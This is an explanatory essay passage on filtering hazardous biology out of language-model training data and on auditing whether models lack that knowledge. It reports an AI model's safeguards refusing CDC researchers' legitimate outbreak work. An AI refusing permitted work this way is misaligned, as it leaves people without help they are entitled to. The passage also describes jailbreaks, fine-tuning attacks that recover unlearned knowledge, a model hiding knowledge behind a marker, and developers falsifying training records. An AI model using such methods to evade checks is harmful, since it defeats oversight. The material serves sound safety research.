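According to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Claude's safeguards hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The investigation also found that OpenAI's executives were reluctant to have their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because people in public health and drug discovery rely on the answers.

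The reports describe refusals and don't suggest that anyone had filtered hantaviruses out of the training data. They do show that legitimate users can urgently need information about sensitive biology. Filtering would have made that need harder to meet quickly. A company can relax its safeguards for a public-health agency within hours, but it can't retrain a filtered model from scratch that fast to add the missing knowledge.

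A filtered model might still have been more useful in this case than a system that blocks the whole subject. If the researchers already had the relevant reports, they could have pasted them into the prompt, and the filtered model would have tried to help. The blocking system would have refused to discuss the reports even then. Filtering would have hurt the researchers more if they had needed the model to suggest something that wasn't in their own material.

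### Three ways to give people access

The simplest arrangement is to give everyone the same restricted model. The developer trains it once and doesn't need to check anyone's identity. This also suits an open-weight model, because the developer has no full model or database to keep private. But it gives up all of u·V, because a vaccine laboratory gets the restricted model too.

Alternatively, the developer can offer a restricted model to the public and a full one to vetted users. With filtering, this takes two training runs, and Anthropic says the cost would be prohibitive for the largest models. GRAM is meant to produce both versions from one run. In the invented example, suppose vetting restores 80% of the value that legitimate users would lose, or $16 million a year. A second training run would be worthwhile only if it and the vetting together cost less than $16 million for each year the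 model stayed in use.

Companies already do something similar. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The public gets Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted users get Mythos 5.1, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Sharing weights avoids a second training run, but the public version still has all the knowledge, which someone could extract with a jailbreak or by stealing the weights. Filtering the public version's training data would reduce both risks to the extent that the filter worked.

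The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer in those fields. A developer could instead send such requests to a model trained on filtered data. This model could be much smaller than the main one and so cheaper to train, but honest users would get weaker answers. The main model would still contain the knowledge, so this wouldn't help if someone stole its weights or got a request past the sorting system.

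The last arrangement uses a single restricted model and adds sensitive material from a protected database to vetted users' prompts, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The developer needs only one training run, can add new papers or withdraw old ones at any time, and can give each laboratory only the material for its own project. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database. But a model given papers in its prompt is probably less useful than one trained on them, especially when an answer depends on hundreds of papers, a case the *Deep Ignorance* experiments didn't test. If this arrangement restored half of the lost value in the invented example, it would be worth up to $10 million a year. That is less than the full model provides, but the arrangement might still be the better choice because it avoids the second training run.

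Both arrangements with vetted access lower *u* and leave *a* mostly unchanged, if the vetting works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested building on the procedures pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous materials. This would suit large companies better than a small university laboratory or a hospital in a poor country. The *Science* paper similarly says that biosecurity rules on data should not shut out researchers from less wealthy institutions. Governments could help by vetting users themselves. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Google DeepMind plans to provide trusted access to its models as part of its work with the lab.

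### What developers disclose

A scientist choosing a model for virology would need to know whether the developer had removed some virology material from the training data. Developers publish model cards and system cards, which describe how they built and tested a model, but these rarely include that information.

| Model | What the developer discloses about filtering |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters made for GPT-4o |
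| GPT-5 | Filtered data for quality, to reduce potential risks and to reduce personal information |
| Gemma 4 | Filtered data for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Used cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification |

The entry for gpt-oss, from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), is the only one of the four that names a hazardous field. OpenAI describes the filtering for GPT-5 in more general terms. The entry for Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, comes from a page by NVIDIA, which also hosts the model. Anthropic uses much the same wording for Fable 5.1 and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Classification" could mean a classifier for weapons research, spam or badly written pages.

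None of these descriptions gives the exclusion rule, the amount of text removed, the filter's recall and precision, or a comparison with an unfiltered model. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a precise list of removed documents could guide an attacker. But a developer could publish the subject of the removed text and the percentage removed without revealing much.

Wallace and colleagues report that, besides using the filters, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. To test the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut, after giving both models the same training to stop refusing. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, which suggests that the cut did not work.

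This isn't surprising, since halving the documents on a subject still leaves a model with plenty to learn from. For the largest model in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, each doubling of the relevant documents added about 3 percentage points of accuracy on average, so halving them might lower accuracy by only 3 points. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini therefore shows little about a filter that removes 98% of the material on a subject. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filters, because Wallace and colleagues don't report training a version of gpt-oss without them.

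Test results can be more informative than descriptions of the training data. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model can evidently still provide a good deal of hazardous help, whatever Anthropic filtered out of its training data. The company relies on safeguards around the model to keep most users from getting that help.

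European rules have also led companies to publish summaries of their training content. Google (2026) released one for the Gemma 4 family in July, and the AI Accountability Lab, which grades these summaries, gave it a C for both transparency and usefulness. Ball and Hackemann (2026) write in *Position* that the EU's AI Act also requires developers to disclose their training methods and data to the authorities. Regulators may therefore learn more than the public does, but that doesn't help a scientist choose a model.

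### The censorship objection

The same filtering that removes virology from a model's training data can also remove the history of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, including training data filters. They think researchers should take this use of their work seriously, but they don't want the research to stop.

Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report in the Financial Times that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building a list of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that the party considers safe for training. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in Simplified Chinese,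 and attribute this to the government's influence on the Chinese text available for training. In effect, the government restricted other developers' datasets by controlling what people could publish.

Ball and Hackemann point out that censoring a model by filtering its training data requires control of the training process, a great deal of computing power and considerable expertise. Refusal training and output filters need far fewer resources, and most of Ball and Hackemann's examples of political censorship involve these methods. China's internet regulator, for instance, reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government can also ban foreign models. Better data filtering would therefore give a determined censor one more tool, but the censor could do a lot without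 it.

But filtering has two features that would appeal to a censor. First, jailbreaks can't recover knowledge that a model never learned. Ball and Hackemann describe a view that jailbreaks provide "freedom insurance", much as private networks let people get around internet censorship. Filtering removes that insurance for the same reason that it protects against weapons. Second, filtering is harder to notice than a refusal, which shows users that there is something the model won't discuss. A model that never learned about an event may give a vague answer or invent one, as VaultGemma did with science articles, and users may not realise that anything is missing. They could paste in an account of the event, but only if they already knew about it.

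Few people need instructions for making a virus more dangerous, but citizens need political facts to judge their government. Ball and Hackemann count a restriction as misuse when it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. Removing a massacre from the training data would meet this definition, but removing a weapon protocol to prevent mass deaths would not. A government could still stretch a rule against "harmful content" to cover a political subject by claiming that the subject threatens national security, so the definition is useful only if someone outside the government and the company can see what they excluded.

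A developer could publish a rule for each subject it excludes, explaining what harm the exclusion should prevent, giving examples of related text it keeps, and reporting how much it removed. This would make it hard to use a rule against methods for enhancing pathogens as cover for removing a history book. The developer could keep the exact search terms and removed documents private but let independent reviewers inspect them. It could also let scientists and historians challenge a rule before the next training run, since correcting a mistake after training would be expensive.

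Outside review works less well when the state is the censor, because the state may choose the reviewers. Ball and Hackemann therefore also call for tests that cover political subjects from many countries and that outsiders can run without the developer's help. Existing tests mostly cover narrower subjects, such as Chinese censorship or models' answers about historical figures. A broader test could show that a model performs unusually badly on one event, although it might not show whether the cause was a filter or a shortage of text.

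Ball and Hackemann's other main remedy is competition. If several companies train models under different rules, users can compare them and notice what one leaves out. This conflicts with removing hazardous knowledge, because removal prevents much less harm if another model still supplies that knowledge. Developers could reduce the conflict by agreeing on a short, published list of technical exclusions and deciding everything else independently. A longer shared list would reduce what users can learn by comparing models, so each addition should require strong evidence.

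## Checking that a model lacks the knowledge

A published exclusion rule shows what a developer meant to leave out, but not whether the model lacks it. Verifying that requires checking whether the training corpus is clean, whether the developer trained the model on that corpus alone, and whether the finished model lacks the capability. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others, because a developer may filter a corpus perfectly and then fine-tune the model on other data, or the model may work out part of the missing knowledge from what remains.

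### Searching the corpus

The simplest audit is a keyword search, which finds every document containing certain terms. It takes little compute even for hundreds of millions of documents, but it misses text that describes the same thing in other words or another language. If the model also trains on images, a text search misses diagrams and photographed pages.

Semantic search can find many paraphrases. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor then retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. Some embedding models also work across languages or match text to images, but they tend to be less reliable for rare languages and specialised jargon. The auditor can still miss a technique by not thinking to search for it.

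To measure how much a search misses, an auditor needs unwanted documents that someone found by other means. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues only partly met this condition when they tested their blocklist on 10,809 unwanted documents. About 90% of these were scientific papers or rewritten versions of papers. The other 1,027 were web pages, but the researchers had selected them from pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it couldn't miss any of them. The blocklist's 98% recall therefore provides no evidence about web pages that cover the subject without using the listed terms.

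An auditor can look for such pages by reading a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. If a share p of them is unwanted, the chance that n random documents are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible after a clean sample, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

O'Brien and colleagues kept about 375 million web pages. If experts read 10,000 of these at random and found nothing, the limit would be about 0.03%, or roughly 112,000 pages, which is more than four times the number of papers in the WMDP-Bio collection. The experts would make better use of their time if they also read pages that the filter only just let through, where mistakes are more likely.

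### Tracing an answer to a document

If the corpus is open, an auditor can also search it for the source of something the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for trillions of tokens of training text. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

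*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the system splits the model's output into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run that also appears in the corpus. It then adjusts the ends of each run to avoid splitting words, and discards any run contained in a longer one. For an output about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and part of a sentence about her Eurovision win in 1988.

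A developer who discovers a leak could use this method to find the document it came from and correct the filter. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's modern knowledge to misdated books in a similar way. But the method can trace a leak only after someone has got the model to reveal it.

OLMoTrace also depends on exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that also appear in many other programs. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It did better than the other method on 7-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed variable. Paraphrasing a fact would also break up exact matches, so finding no match doesn't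 show that the fact is missing from the corpus.

### Proving which data a developer used

A clean corpus is useful only if the developer trained the model on it and nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who first trains a model on privately collected data, then trains it on the approved data and mentions only the second stage.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to verify what data a model was trained on. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor then repeats a few segments of the training run. Repeating the whole run would be the most direct check, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

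For each chosen segment, the auditor starts from the checkpoint before it, Wᵢ₋₁, and trains on the data that the developer says came next. This gives new weights Ŵᵢ to compare with the developer's next checkpoint, Wᵢ. They won't match exactly, because of small random differences in how the hardware does the calculations. The auditor therefore divides the difference by the average distance that the weights moved:

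error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

A small error suggests that the declared data really did produce the checkpoint.

The auditor can check the other segments more cheaply by testing for memorisation. Models briefly do better on text they have just trained on than on similar text they haven't seen. For a document d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

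If the developer has reported the training run truthfully, M jumps at the checkpoint just after the model trains on d, then gradually falls. If the developer made up a checkpoint or skipped much of the declared data, the jump is smaller or missing. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

A dishonest developer might also look for a harmless dataset that would produce the same final weights, or start from weights that had already learned something else. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hash determines the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. A false dataset would therefore give a different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints.

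The method is weakest against secret additions, which matter most for dataset restriction. Auditors can't test whether a model memorised documents they don't know about. Choi and colleagues simulated this with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, adding either 50% more ordinary web text or 5% code to one segment. The memorisation test missed both additions, but they changed the weights by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

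Even the smaller addition came to about 25 million tokens, and a developer could add hazardous material with far fewer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments. If the weights show nothing unusual, the auditor has to choose segments to repeat at random. If one segment out of 1,000 was altered, repeating 10 would give a 1% chance of finding it.

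Choi and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The auditor needs access to the weights, the training data, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the training. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because the training data don't exist before training starts. Many developers now use reinforcement learning after pretraining, so an auditor would need another way to check that stage.

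### Cryptographic proofs and hardware records

A developer who doesn't want to share its weights or data could, in principle, use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it produced a model by training on a particular dataset. Such a proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. But this method is far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Another system takes around 100 hours to prove differentially private training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures.

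The models in *Deep Ignorance* trained for about 131,000 steps. The proofs would take 3.7 years at 15 minutes per step, and a step would take much longer to prove for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters than for VGG-11.

Liang and colleagues propose that the developer prove a finished model's test results instead. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which hides them but prevents the developer from substituting others later. The auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves the committed model's score on it. Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the model's main operations, not a complete proof.

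This would stop a developer from tuning a model to the auditor's questions or reporting another model's score. But the proof provides no direct evidence about the training data, and a model that has the knowledge but doesn't reveal it can get the same score as one that lacks it.

Hardware attestation is another possibility. A processor with a secret key signs a record of the program it ran, with hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced. The processor does the ordinary training calculations, so this should add much less work than a zero-knowledge proof of every step. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The record must begin with random weights and cover every later training stage, because a processor's record doesn't include training done on other machines.

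*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a related system, in which chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then ask the developer which data and settings produced a snapshot, and repeat selected parts of the training to check the answer. The developer would probably not want to show inspectors the data, so the checks would have to work without giving them direct access to it. Even a perfect record would show only which files the developer used, so someone would still have to search them for hazardous material.

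### Membership inference

Outsiders often have access only to the finished model, but they can use membership inference to guess whether a particular record was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise differences between a classifier's predictions on its training records and on new ones. With a language model, the simplest approach is to check whether its loss on a text is unusually low.

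Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that these attacks are not reliable evidence that a model trained on a text, because nobody can tell how often they give false alarms. Measuring the false alarm rate would require models trained in the same way without the text, which is too expensive for large models.

They suggest more reliable alternatives, including canaries, which are special strings placed in a document. Suppose an author chooses one of 1,000 random strings and publishes it. If a model never saw the document, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published string a higher probability than all the others.

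A canary can help show that a model trained on a document, but not that it didn't. Showing that it didn't would require a test that almost never misses a text the model trained on. A model trained on a document only once may retain too little of it for a test to detect, but still learn the subject from many such documents. A developer might also remove the canary and keep the rest of the text.

Membership inference tests also often give false alarms for records that merely resemble the training data, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of those records it was trained on. A positive result might therefore be enough to suspect that a filter missed material on a subject, but not to show that it missed a particular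 document.

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the risk of misuse depends instead on whether the model knows the facts, which it may have learned from other texts.

A model's exact reproduction of a text doesn't prove that the text was in its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a test of this. Researchers give a model the first 25 tokens of training documents and look for cases where it produces the next 25 exactly. They then remove every exact copy of a sample of these passages from the training data and train a new model.

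*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can still complete some passages that were removed from their training data. Under a stricter filter based on matches of only five tokens, the passages they could still complete included a series of dates, the alphabet and a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. A model can continue a series of dates by counting, and it can learn about the presidents from lists in other formats. Exact completion is strong evidence that a model was trained on a text only when the text would be hard to predict from anything else, as with a random key or a whole novel.

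### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Testing what the model can do doesn't require identifying its training data, but test scores can be misleading too. On WMDP-Bio, random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they were given the answer options without the questions. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

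This is why O'Brien and colleagues used stricter versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving 868. The other is a cloze version with 1,076 questions, which omits the 197 that require seeing the options together. The table shows how much the multiple-choice scores depend on which questions are included.

| Model | All questions | The 405 removed questions | The 868 remaining questions |
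|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strongly filtered model scored 15 points above chance on the full set of questions, which could suggest that it retained a good deal of knowledge, but it scored no better than chance on the cloze test.

But by removing questions, the stricter tests can also miss some of a model's knowledge. The strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on the removed questions and by only 9 on the others. If models had answered the removed questions only from cues such as answer length, filtering biology out of the training data should have made little difference. The models probably also used some biology to recognise plausible answers, as an expert could.

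The cloze test is difficult even for models that know more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test but only 46.3% on the cloze version. A model may know a fact but not give a high probability to the exact wording of the answer. A safety rule that requires a score below 30%, for example, would set a very different standard depending on which version of the benchmark was used. A low score is easier to interpret when it can be compared with the score of an unfiltered model trained on the same budget.

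No set of questions can rule out that a model has knowledge its answers don't reveal. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that researchers testing methods that change a model's weights usually accept the model's answers to test questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. But Lee and colleagues' Token Inoculation model scored below chance on WMDP-Bio while still having the hazardous knowledge, which was accessible through its marker.

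### Retraining as a test for hidden knowledge

One way to look for hidden knowledge is to fine-tune the model on the forbidden subject and see how quickly it improves. Che and colleagues restored most of a model's unlearned biology knowledge within 16 fine-tuning steps, probably because the model had never lost it. But Deeb and Roger point out that no standard number of steps separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Some methods also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge. A model trained from scratch on filtered data can provide a comparison, but most developers don't have one.

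Deeb and Roger designed a test that depends less on speed. They took facts that don't help a model guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into two sets, T and V. After using an unlearning method on both sets, they retrained the model on T and tested it on V. Retraining on T shouldn't teach the model the facts in V, so if its answers about V improve, the retraining has probably brought out knowledge that was still in the weights.

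They define complete removal using mutual information. If Y is the answer to a question, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, then complete removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so accuracy on V serves as a rough indication. If accuracy is high, the model must still contain the information. If it is near chance, the information is probably gone, although a better attack might still find it.

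Deeb and Roger mainly tested unlearning on Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. For facts learned in pretraining, they measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. A model with no knowledge would still have a rate above zero because it could guess, but if the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, for example, guessing would give a rate of only 36%.

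To check that T wasn't simply teaching the model V, they used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned these birth years scored at most 31.2% after retraining on T, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then trained a model to hide some people's birth years while still revealing others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birth years from 35% to 83%.

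A developer could use the same test on a filtered model. If retraining on some facts about the forbidden subject sharply improved the model's answers about other, unrelated facts in that subject, the filter probably missed a lot. A lack of improvement would support the claim that the model lacks those other facts, but wouldn't prove it. Deeb and Roger note that a model could store each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts would not bring out the others.

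The test also works poorly for skills. Practising one programming problem helps with others, so it is hard to find two sets of problems where practising one doesn't help with the other. The same is true of planning experiments. The test can therefore show whether a model is hiding particular facts about viruses, but is less suited to measuring whether it could guide someone through a project.

### Using the results in a safety case

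A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. It can rest on inability, meaning that the model couldn't help with a dangerous task even if someone got past all its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence of inability. Tampering should bring out knowledge that the model still has but doesn't normally reveal.

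Che and colleagues tested whether tampering with a model could also help predict how well it would withstand new prompts. Testers cannot try every prompt, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 20 tokens long. Even a large set of tests therefore gives only a minimum for what the model can do.

Che and colleagues used five prompt-based attacks and six kinds of tampering on 65 models that had undergone unlearning. Fine-tuning attacks tended to work best on the models that were most vulnerable to prompts, and they usually recovered more knowledge than prompts did. For example, the best prompt-based attack on a model unlearned with RMU raised its WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 34%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 57%. The researchers compare testing with fine-tuning to designing a building to bear several times its expected load, since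 a model that withstands fine-tuning is less likely to reveal the knowledge in response to new prompts.

This pattern does not always hold. On the original model, before any unlearning, the best prompt-based attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack scored 71%. The attacks also had a lot in common, with three underlying factors explaining 89% of the variation in their success, so a new attack that worked in a different way might not fit the pattern.

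A claim that a model can't do something has to specify the task, the tools the model has and how much fine-tuning the tests included. For an open-weight model, the claim can hold only up to some amount of further training. If the developer later fine-tunes the model or connects it to a search tool, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

### What 1,000 failed attempts show

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get hazardous information from a model, and all of them fail. The formula for a clean sample of documents also applies here. With 95% confidence, the success rate is at most

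1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But the tests can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A model with many users would need much larger tests. To keep the chance of any success in a million attempts below 1%, the success rate must be at most about 1 in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million attempts with no successes.

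The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers ask 20 questions in 50 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, they have effectively made only 20 attempts. The upper limit on the success rate is then about 14% instead of 0.3%.

Even a very large test may not predict how often real attacks succeed, because attackers don't choose prompts at random from the testers' list. They can learn from each failure, try other languages, break a task into harmless questions or, with an open-weight model, change the weights. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can share it, so others may succeed on their first attempt. With a model like Lee and colleagues', a million ordinary prompts might fail while one with the marker in the right place succeeds. But expert testers may do better than most real attackers, so the success rate in practice could also be lower than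 in the tests, and we can't tell from the statistics alone which is more likely.
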